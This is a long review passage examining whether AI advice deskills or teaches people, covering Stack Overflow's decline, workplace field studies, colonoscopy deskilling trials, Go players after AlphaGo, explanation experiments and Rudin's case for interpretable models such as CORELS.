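A drop in new questions doesn't necessarily mean a drop in knowledge. Stack Overflow still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and the number of new questions doesn't measure how many people read them. The company responded to reports that the site was dead in an October 2026 post, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). In the company's survey, 64% of respondents visited less often for simple questions, and developers reported asking more advanced ones. But if even 1% of the questions in November 2022 were advanced, that month had more advanced questions than September 2026 had questions in total. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports that experts are also leaving.

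Programmers may be doing the same thinking as before, but in private chats and company documents. Kallel and El Louadi point out that question counts can't distinguish this from a real fall in effort. If the effort has only moved, the counts don't support the model's mechanism. Public knowledge suffers either way, because outsiders can't find or correct an answer in a private chat. Cornelißen describes five members of a team asking their AI assistants the same question and getting five slightly different answers. Because such conversations are private, an AI company that keeps them may have knowledge that the programmers' own profession lacks.

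The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study which found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in subject areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. PPC Land reports that human visits to Wikipedia fell 8% in a year, but visits measure reading, and the model is about contributions.

### What intelligible advice would change

Knowledge collapses in the model because AI advice replaces people's effort, not because the AI is opaque. The model represents AI advice as an estimate of known precision and has no variable for whether anyone can follow the reasoning behind it. If the hospital's record system added up the printed points score automatically, it would discourage effort as much as an equally accurate neural network. An opaque network that gave poor advice would do less damage than either. The mechanism is closest to deskilling, and *Is AI making us stupid?*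 (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) argues that this risk depends on how people use AI.

Intelligible advice would therefore help only if it changed some quantity in the equations. For example, people might pick up general knowledge by reading the reasons for the advice. In the toy case at a = 0.6, AI replaces 0.6G of effort. If reading the reasons yielded a sixth of the general knowledge that this effort would have produced, the effective total would rise from 0.4G to 0.5G, and the stock would stop shrinking.

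A sixth is harder to reach than it sounds, because the reasons have to contain something the community doesn't already know. A nurse who rereads last year's score learns nothing about this year's patients. But Barry Jacobsen learned from the soybean rules because the program had found distinctions he had missed.

Intelligible advice could also complement people's effort, making that effort more rewarding. The nurse who knows about the missing ramp can use that knowledge alongside the points score, and an analyst who checks her objection adds to what the hospital knows.

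Related work starts from Rogers' paradox, a result in the theory of cultural evolution. Copying other people takes little effort, but it doesn't necessarily leave a population better off, because copying spreads until too few people gather fresh information. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a version with AI in which people escape the paradox if they work out the answer for themselves after a copied one fails. Someone who can read the reasons for an answer may recognise that it is bad before acting on it.

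But intelligibility could also speed up the loss. Hatherley and colleagues argue that doctors are more likely to follow advice they understand. Suppose nurses distrust an opaque network so much that they treat its accuracy of 0.6 as if it were 0.4. They keep making an effort, and the toy model's stock of knowledge grows 1% a period. If an equally accurate score that they trust fully replaces the network, the stock shrinks 1% a period. Distrust of a black box thus protects effort as the regulator's noise does, but in both cases patients lose the benefit of good advice.

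## Observation at work: what happens to professional knowledge when algorithms arrive

In the economic models, a worker who receives an algorithm's advice either relies on it or makes her own effort. Researchers who spent months or years in workplaces also saw people pretend to follow an algorithm, dispute its output, or quietly substitute their own judgment.

### The salespeople who played along

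*Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) reports on two years of fieldwork in the sales department of a large telecoms company. The department's 100 account managers sold to other businesses. They knew their customers from frequent lunches and sporting events, and some kept track of customers' family lives. Data scientists who were unfamiliar with selling then introduced a model to find sales opportunities in large sets of past data.

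The account managers disliked this approach, but they claimed to be using the model while working as before. The data scientists hid how little the account managers used it and told senior management the model was a great success. Senior management believed them and adopted the model fully, and the account managers eventually lost their jobs. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), which summarises the study, quotes the study's warning that managers can make radical changes without real evidence that the new way works better.

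The company lost its account managers' knowledge of its customers because it dismissed them. Their skill hadn't faded through disuse, since they had never stopped using it. A model that anyone could read might have led to the same dismissals. The case also shows a practical weakness in London's argument that tested accuracy is enough. Somebody has to run the test, and this company replaced its sales staff on the basis of a false report.

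The two groups couldn't learn from each other because they disagreed about what kind of information mattered, Pachidi and Huysman (2024) report in *Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists*. Aydin Bergfalk (2026) mapped friction between a business's view of the sales process and its sales agents' view in *Intelligence as Situated, Ethical, and Attentive*.

An algorithm can also replace the way a profession makes decisions together. *“Rolling Up the Leaf Node” To New Levels of Analysis* draws on ten months of fieldwork at a retail technology company with more than 200 fashion buyers. An algorithmic structure came to replace the bureaucratic one that had coordinated the buyers' decisions. Experienced buyers presumably knew how to get a decision through the old structure, and that knowledge is of little use in the new one.

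### The police staff who replaced the predictions

The Dutch police introduced a learning algorithm to predict where and when crimes would occur. *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is a 31-month study of one department as it introduced the algorithm. A group of intelligence officers had the job of translating the algorithm's output for police managers.

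At first these officers knew little about the algorithm or police work. They passed on lists of predictions, which didn't work. They then tried to find out how the algorithm reached its predictions, so that they could interpret them for the managers. They never found out, but they learned a good deal about policing, and their advice began to suit the police's needs. In the end they substituted their own judgments for the algorithm's predictions. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, an earlier paper by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman from the same fieldwork, notes that the department had meant these officers only to support police officers, yet they became increasingly influential in steering police action.

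An intelligence officer who interprets a prediction she can't trace is producing a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection to such explanations applies to hers too. Opacity also let the officers take over, because managers couldn't compare the officers' advice with the algorithm's reasons.

Human knowledge did not shrink in this department. The intelligence officers knew far more about policing at the end than at the start, but they didn't learn it from the algorithm. If the algorithm found a real pattern in burglaries, nobody at the department learned what it was.

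The substitution also makes the algorithm hard to evaluate. Suppose it picks 20 streets to patrol, and an officer swaps eight of them for streets where she thinks burglary is more likely. If burglaries then fall, an analyst who doesn't know about the swap will credit the algorithm. The telecoms managers had the same problem, because they judged a model by the results of people who weren't using it.

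### Radiologists and bankers

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists at a major US hospital. Three departments used AI tools, one for breast cancer, one for lung cancer and one for bone age. In all three, the tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first opinion and came without an explanation, which left the radiologist less certain.

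To assess bone age, for example, a radiologist looks at an X-ray of a child's hand and estimates how far the skeleton has matured. Suppose she estimates ten years and a machine-learning tool estimates eleven. She can look at the X-ray again, but she can't tell from the number where to look, or whether the tool detected something she missed or made a mistake.

Radiologists in only one of the three departments consistently used the AI results in their final judgments. They did so by relating the results to their own knowledge and trying to explain the difference, a practice Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this and left the AI results out of their decisions.

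In those two departments, the tools' opacity protected the radiologists' practice, but the hospital got little from the tools. The nurses who distrusted the network in the toy version of the knowledge-collapse model were in a similar position. The third department doesn't fit that model, because unexplained answers made people there work harder. Fieldwork of this kind can't show whether the extra work made their diagnoses more accurate.

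The organisational researcher Callen Anthony found a similar split among investment bankers in *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (2021). Some bankers questioned how their analytical tools produced results, while others treated the tools as black boxes, a practice her subtitle calls "black boxing".

A tool can therefore be opaque in practice even if its user could inspect how it works. Suppose a program values a company at twelve times its yearly profit of £10 million, because similar companies sell for about that multiple. A banker who asks which companies it counted as similar may find that half of them are in another industry, and that the right multiple is eight. The valuation then falls from £120 million to £80 million, and she has learned something about the industry. A colleague who pastes £120 million into a presentation without checking misses that opportunity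 to learn, although he used the same interpretable tool.

These are close studies of a few organisations, with no comparison group working without the algorithm. They are good evidence that people respond to opaque tools in very different ways, but not of how common each response is. They also didn't measure how well people could do the job unaided after a period of using the algorithm.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

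Colonoscopy makes such a measurement possible. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. An AI detector watches the same video and marks anything that looks like a polyp, the general name for such growths. The detector helps while it is on. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which detectors raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

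In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had started using an AI detector performed when it was off. Four Polish centres began using the detector in late 2021 as part of a trial. The equipment automatically enabled it on some days and disabled it on others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the detector arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival to give the doctors time to get used to it.

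The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%), about 39 fewer patients than at the old rate. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a small decline to a large one. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

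Spadaccini and colleagues cite an estimate that each extra point of detection goes with a 3% lower risk of cancer. At that rate, a lasting fall of six points would raise the risk by about a fifth. But the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, about 0.06 per examination. These are the adenomas most likely to become cancer, so the true harm may be smaller.

The patients had changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the detectors arrived. That freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. People who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the result hardly changed. But they had no recorded reason for the examination in 37% of cases, and they grouped patients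 only as under 60 or as 60 and over, although age was the strongest predictor.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some of this confounding probably remains. Zhou also notes that nobody recorded how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. Those times could have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

The examinations with AI are also hard to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Perhaps the doctors had become so much worse that the detector made up only half the loss, or perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas and the detector was helping as usual. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made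 worse. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the unassisted doctors in each trial had used AI before.

The loss was also uneven: the detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group of 19 doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women did fewer than a third of the examinations but accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. A group that starts with an unusually high rate will often fall back by chance, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres that began with the highest rates. Still, the rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

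In the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez classes the Polish result as a "signal", which seems about right. The label covers findings that rest on a single study or on a design open to confounding.

### The Norwegian study

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) was published eight months after the Polish paper's journal issue. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics as each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other six had done more. Yuichi Mori, the second author, is also the last author of the Polish paper.

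| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all unassisted | 5,013 over three phases |
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unassisted, before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| With AI on | 25.3% (from a further 734 examinations) | Experienced 26.7%, inexperienced 39.5% |
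| Unassisted, after exposure to AI | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3%, with AI removed |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected some of that gain to last, because the doctors might learn from the marks on the screen. Almost none of it remained after adjustment for differences between the patients. The unadjusted detection rate was 31.9% before AI and 36.3% in the last phase, after AI was removed, but the patients in the last phase were older and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps more likely to be found. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

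### Why both results could be right

The Polish study's rate includes adenomas of any size, whereas the Norwegian study's rate leaves out polyps that the doctor judged to be under 5 mm. AI detectors help most with small growths. In one trial that Sánchez describes, a detector raised the share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. If doctors rely on the detector to find the smallest growths, they will miss those without it, and the loss would not appear in the Norwegian rate. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation.

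Another difference is that the Polish doctors still used AI on some days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the detector is gone. For the experienced doctors, the average examination in the last phase came about four months after the average examination with AI, which is plenty of time to get back into the habit of looking.

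It is unclear what the Polish doctors lost, if anything. They had done about 39 examinations each with AI in the second period, plus some while getting used to it. The Norwegian doctors averaged 134 with AI and showed no clear loss. Someone with nearly three decades of practice seems unlikely to forget what a polyp looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change over so short a time. They use this argument to rule out other causes of the decline, but it also counts against forgetting.

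They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while a detector was on, and another in which mammogram readers found less when they expected AI support. This would still count as deskilling, and a missed adenoma harms the patient whatever the cause. But the cause affects the remedy, because a doctor who has forgotten something needs retraining, while one who has stopped concentrating may only need to know that the detector is off.

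The Norwegian experts may also never have relied much on AI. It didn't improve their detection rate while it was on, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Zhou reports a similar lack of benefit at Stanford, where doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with a detector and 41.8% without one.

Another consideration is statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Pedersen and colleagues planned their study to detect a rise of five points while AI was on. A rough calculation, which ignores differences between doctors, suggests the study had about a 90% chance of detecting a lasting fall of six points in the experienced group, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall of three. Power was even lower for the inexperienced group, which did only 476 of the planned 688 examinations in the last phase.

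The two results are compatible. Both teams report an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding something after AI divided by the odds before, so a figure below 1 means a decline. The interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89 for the Polish doctors and from 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced Norwegian doctors. The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, a loss of between two and five points for a doctor who starts at 28%. The comparison is loose because the studies measured different outcomes, but it shows that "no significant change" in Norway doesn't refute a moderate loss in Poland.

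Neither study can settle the matter. A study that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI and then tested them all unaided would help. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI arrived. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

### A mark that the doctor can check

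We would learn little about opacity even from a perfect study of this kind. The detector's network is as hard to interpret as the hospital's readmission model, but it marks a particular spot. The doctor can look at that spot, decide whether it is a polyp, and send it to a pathologist if she removes it, so she doesn't need to know how the network found it, just as the astronomers who checked the Hubble asteroid trails didn't.

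The colonoscopy studies test what happens when people stop practising a skill or stop paying attention. A detector that explained every mark might cause the same decline. The nurse who is given a patient's readmission risk of 0.31 has a different problem, because she has nothing to look at to check the score and must make her decision before she knows whether the patient will come back.

Doctors can check the detector's marks for themselves, which may also explain why the inexperienced ones kept so little of their gain. A detector of this kind mostly marks things that a trained doctor would recognise once she looked. It can show a trainee that she missed something, but she probably learns no new idea about polyps from it.

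### Go players after AlphaGo

Go programs produced new ideas. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Its strategy came from deep networks, and its developers couldn't fully explain its moves.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined how this affected human play in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They collected more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they used a Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after the move with the chance after the program's own choice. A smaller gap between the two meant a better decision. If a player's move left her with a 52% chance and the program's choice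 would have left her with 55%, the gap was three percentage points.

Professional Go players began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good decisions. For instance, teachers had long discouraged players from invading a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game, but strong programs did it often, and professionals began to do it too.

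This is the opposite of deskilling, and it happened with systems that were more opaque to their users than a polyp detector is. A Go program gives a move and an estimated chance of winning, but no reason. A player can, however, try any other move, see the program's reply, and repeat this as often as they like. This resembles the radiologists' interrogation, with much faster feedback. A doctor can't repeat the same colonoscopy to see what happens if she looks somewhere else.

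Professional players also have different incentives from the hospital's nurses. Players aren't allowed to consult a program during a tournament game, so one who lets her own judgment decline will lose. In the knowledge-collapse model, advice that she can use only in training makes her effort more productive rather than replacing it. The hospital has no such rule, and a nurse can read the network's figure for every patient.

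The Go study also has weaknesses. It compares play before and after 2016 but has no comparison group of professionals who did not use the programs, so other changes in training may have contributed to the improvement. It also uses a Go program to score the moves, so a player who has memorised a sequence from a similar program will score well until the sequence ends. Better moves also do not prove better understanding. A professional who invades at the 3-3 point gets the same score whether she is copying programs because the move wins, which is intellectual debt in Zittrain's sense, or has worked out what she gains by it and can teach that to a pupil.

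There was also no readable Go program of the same strength for comparison. The study shows that people can improve by studying an opaque system, but not whether they would have learned more, or sooner, from one whose reasoning they could follow.

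## Controlled experiments: whether people learn from intelligible models

An experimenter can make the comparison that Go lacks. She can build two tools that give the same answers, show one group how the answers are produced and another group only the answers, and then test what each group knows. The test should distinguish following a tool from learning from it. A nurse can follow the hospital's points score if she can work out what total it will give a patient. She has learned from it if using it makes her better at judging new patients without it. People can follow a score without learning from it, just as they can cook from a recipe and forget it by the next day.

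Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires that people learn from what a program tells them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that this makes explanation an empirical matter, because researchers have to check whether people can use what they are told.

### Rules that students could apply but not find

In 2016, Muggleton and colleagues tested the criterion with 43 cognitive science students in Osnabrück, who already knew some logic programming. The students saw results from an invented branch of chemistry and had to work out the rule behind them, which was a disguised definition of "grandparent". A program called Metagol had learned the rule from the same results.

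Of the 22 students who first looked for the rule themselves, one found it. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about the invented chemistry. After reading Metagol's version of the rule, they averaged 5.24 on a comparable test. A separate group of 21 students read the rule without trying to find it first and averaged 4.33, so practice on the first test can't explain most of the gain.

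Even the smaller of these gaps is large, at more than one standard deviation. But the students may have had the rule in front of them while they answered. In a companion experiment with the same kind of questionnaire, the definitions stayed on the screen beside the questions. If that happened here too, the students showed that they could follow a rule they couldn't have found, but it is unknown whether they would have remembered it.

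In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) removed the explanations before the final test. They first used noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect, partly because adults already play it well, so they disguised the game as one about capturing islands. A program learned the winning strategy as logical rules, which the researchers turned into text and pictures. They analysed results from 58 online participants with middling first scores. Half studied practice positions with explanations, and the other half saw only which moves were right.

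For positions winnable in one move, the explanations made no difference. For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better afterwards (p = 0.028). The short rule for these wins is to leave yourself two lines that each need one more piece and leave your opponent none. For wins in three moves, the group with explanations got worse (p = 0.005). The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses, and very few participants mentioned more than two of its conditions when they described their strategies.

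Ai and colleagues conclude that a useful explanation must fit a "cognitive window". It has to be short enough to take in, and applying it has to be easier than solving the problem from scratch. This is Michie's human window, which they try to measure. Harm in a group of 29 people playing one board game is thin evidence, but the proposed cause is plausible, since someone who remembers only part of a rule may do worse than someone using common sense.

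Teaching in stages may be a remedy. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people understood more when they met the concepts in order of increasing complexity. Some also rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones.

The early studies used hand-made templates to turn logic into English. In 2025 Muggleton and colleagues tried language models instead. One group studied examples alone, another read explanations language models had written from learned rules, and a third read short explanations by an expert. The paper's title says the language models' explanations "Do Not Yet Suffice" for teaching the strategy.

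### The apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came closest to comparing two tools that differ only in whether people can see how they work. In its four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online priced New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some saw the formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first three experiments, the formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

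People who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing what it would predict, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistics). But their own price estimates for ordinary apartments were no more accurate, and no closer to the model's, than those of people with an eight-fact black box.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who saw the formula had the information to spot this mistake, but in three of the four experiments they corrected the price less than people who didn't see it. The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second and fourth.

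Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. It also disappeared in the fourth experiment for people who read a warning about the unusual combination of rooms. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output, worse even than people who saw none of its workings.

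This casts some doubt on the claim that a readable score helps a nurse object. She can dispute the two points for a long stay only if she notices that the man was waiting for a ramp, and adding up points may distract her from him. Asking for her own judgment before showing her the score might help. However, the participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms regardless of what the screen showed.

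None of the four main experiments tested whether people had learned to price apartments without the model, but a pilot study incidentally suggested that some people learned from it. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-fact formula on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the prediction, apparently because they had absorbed the prices per bathroom and per square foot. If so, they had probably picked up the model's mistake about bathrooms too.

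Bad AI advice can mislead professionals too. Sánchez cites studies in which doctors read medical images much less accurately when an AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

An explanation would not necessarily protect doctors from a biased model. Suppose the model leans towards diagnosing pneumonia whenever a patient is 80 or older, and the doctor also gets a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced it. The map would not show the rule about age. Rudin could fairly reply that an interpretable model would show it, but the bathroom experiments suggest that showing the rule might not be enough.

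### Withholding the answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured learning directly. They showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each nutritional fact came up three times: once in a test beforehand, once with some form of help from a simulated AI that was always right, and once in a test afterwards.

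The researchers scored learning as the share of the possible improvement a person achieved, so someone who went from 50% to 75% correct scored 0.5. As a baseline, every participant also answered some questions without AI and received only "Correct" or "Not quite" as feedback.

| What the AI showed | Participants | Learning with AI | Learning at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and an explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
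| The same, after the person had made a first choice | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| An explanation only | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices while they had it, but only the explanation without a recommendation improved their later, unaided choices. Someone who began with half the answers right would end up with about 67% right after explanations alone, compared with 57% in the baseline condition. A replication with roughly 300 people supported these conclusions.

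When the screen said only "Avocados are a significant source of fat", people had to work out which meal to choose. Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from navigation research. In one study, people who saw their position on a map found their way as well as people who also got arrows telling them when to turn, and they learned more about the area.

Comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row because the three designs were tested in separate experiments. The first used mostly unpaid volunteers and the third mostly paid workers, although the replication used only volunteers. The explanations were also unusually good because they gave facts, such as facts about avocados, that are true whether or not a computer uses them. Many explanations of real models instead describe a formula, such as "$350,000 for each bathroom", and people can learn about the world from these only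 where the model represents it correctly.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared different explanations of the same AI recommendation. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. For Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggested pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. A contrastive explanation compared pilates only with resistance training, the choice most people would make: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does much more for flexibility. To predict the likely wrong answer, the researchers trained a second model on laypeople's choices.

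Participants then worked through five new cases without help. Those who had read contrastive explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% after practice with no AI. The advantage over ordinary explanations was 0.35 standard deviations, or less than half a question on the five-question test. Ordinary explanations had an estimated benefit of 0.30 standard deviations over practice alone, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This does not show that ordinary explanations teach nothing.

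Learning more did not make people better at resisting bad advice. The AI was wrong in four of the 14 practice cases, and participants followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Among people who had AI help, how competent they felt did not correlate with how much they learned, which fits Messeri and Crockett's warning about illusions of understanding. A hospital that asked its nurses whether a new tool was teaching them anything would therefore get an unreliable answer.

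### Readable code and weaker programmers

The neural network behind an AI coding assistant is opaque, but programmers can read the code it writes and ask about any line. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether that is enough for them to learn. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

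The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations and was widest on debugging questions. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could have been chance. Shen and Tamkin attribute the higher scores in the group without AI to participants having to fix errors themselves.

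How participants used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four had it write everything and averaged 39%. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their code and averaged 24%. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. The two who generated code and then asked the assistant about it averaged 86%, but two people are far too few to support any advice. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

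The instructions didn't encourage learning. Participants received a flat fee of $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could. But many workplaces impose similar pressure, so the result may apply there too. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which require the programmer to ask fewer questions.

This experiment compared AI help with no AI help, so it can't isolate the effect of opacity. It does show that people can skip the work of understanding something even when they can read all of it and ask for explanations. Of the 25 AI users whose screens were recorded, 21 asked for at least one explanation. The loss also differs from deskilling, because these programmers had no prior skill with Trio.

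### Designing a score that teaches

The hospital's five-item score is short enough to fit most people's cognitive window, but nurses would learn little from it if the record system displayed the items and the total together. The system could instead show which items apply to a patient and prompt nurses for their own judgment before revealing the total. If nurses tend to overlook earlier hospital stays, the explanation could address that mistake. New staff could start with patients to whom only one or two items apply.

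These changes would take time that a ward may not have. In the nutrition experiment, withholding the recommendation did no visible harm because the explanation was almost enough to choose between the two meals. Five facts about a man with heart failure are a much weaker basis for a decision, and a nurse without the total might send the home visit to the wrong patient. The hospital could avoid that risk by having nurses practice on past cases and showing them the total immediately for current patients.

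We can still only guess whether nurses would know more after six months with this score than after six months with the network. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared open and closed versions of the same model, but did not take the model away and test what people had learned. Two other teams, Gajos and Mamykina, and Buçinca and colleagues, did test people without help, but neither included a group that got recommendations with no explanation. Both also tested people within minutes of helping them. The median participant in the first nutrition experiment finished the whole study in six minutes.

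A longer trial would be hard to run, partly because it is difficult to keep people away from other AI tools. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings lowered that only to about 25%. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check compliance, but a hospital can't record its nurses' screens, phones and conversations for six months.

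The trial would also need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, it would need about 130 people in each group, or 260 in total. Because nurses on the same ward talk to one another, the hospital would have to assign whole wards to one tool or the other. If each ward had ten nurses, and differences between wards accounted for a twentieth of the variation in skill, the total would rise to about 370 nurses on 37 wards. The two tools would also have to stay equally accurate throughout, so nobody could update one without checking it against the other.

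Ordinary records are easier to collect than experimental data, but they rarely isolate the cause. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) sorts existing studies by whether researchers assigned access to AI at random and whether they measured what people could do without it. It also describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments that allowed AI than in supervised exams that didn't. The exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap could not show how AI had affected the students' learning. The paper argues that researchers could get better evidence with instruments they already have.

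## Model comparisons and case reports: what intelligibility costs and what it catches

A hospital has to choose between a points score and a neural network without a trial of what staff learn from each. If the score predicts as well as the network, the score is the easy choice, because nurses can read it and patients lose nothing. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks readable models usually do predict as well when the data are a table of meaningful facts about each case. In years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, lending and power grids, she had not found a high-stakes decision that needed a black box.

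Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation that always matched its model would make the model unnecessary. She also warns that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model calculates them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest and whose workings are secret. The formula included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS did not use race.

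Rudin also argues that long, hidden calculations make mistakes more likely. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

Readability can even improve accuracy. Rudin's team spent years predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy records dating back to the 1880s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the logistic regressions, and their comments exposed faults in the data. Correcting those faults helped more than changing the algorithm.

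### Three rules for predicting rearrest

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) tested Rudin's claim on ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida. Their program, CORELS, produced this list, in which the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction.

| Order | Person | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male, aged 18 to 20 | Arrest within two years |
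| 2 | Aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences | Arrest within two years |
| 3 | More than three earlier offences | Arrest within two years |
| 4 | Anyone else | No arrest |

On people outside the training data, CORELS's lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Both figures varied by about two percentage points between test groups, so the two were about equally accurate. Both are mediocre predictors, wrong for about one person in three. A random forest did no better on the same data.

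CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

error + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a fourth rule has to cut the error on the training data by at least one percentage point to earn its place. There are far too many possible lists to try them all. For each unfinished list, CORELS therefore calculates the best value that any way of finishing it could reach, and drops the list if it has already found a better one. In this way it can prove that no other list made from its candidate rules does better on the training data. Older programs could not offer such a proof, so when they returned a poor list, nobody knew whether a good one existed.

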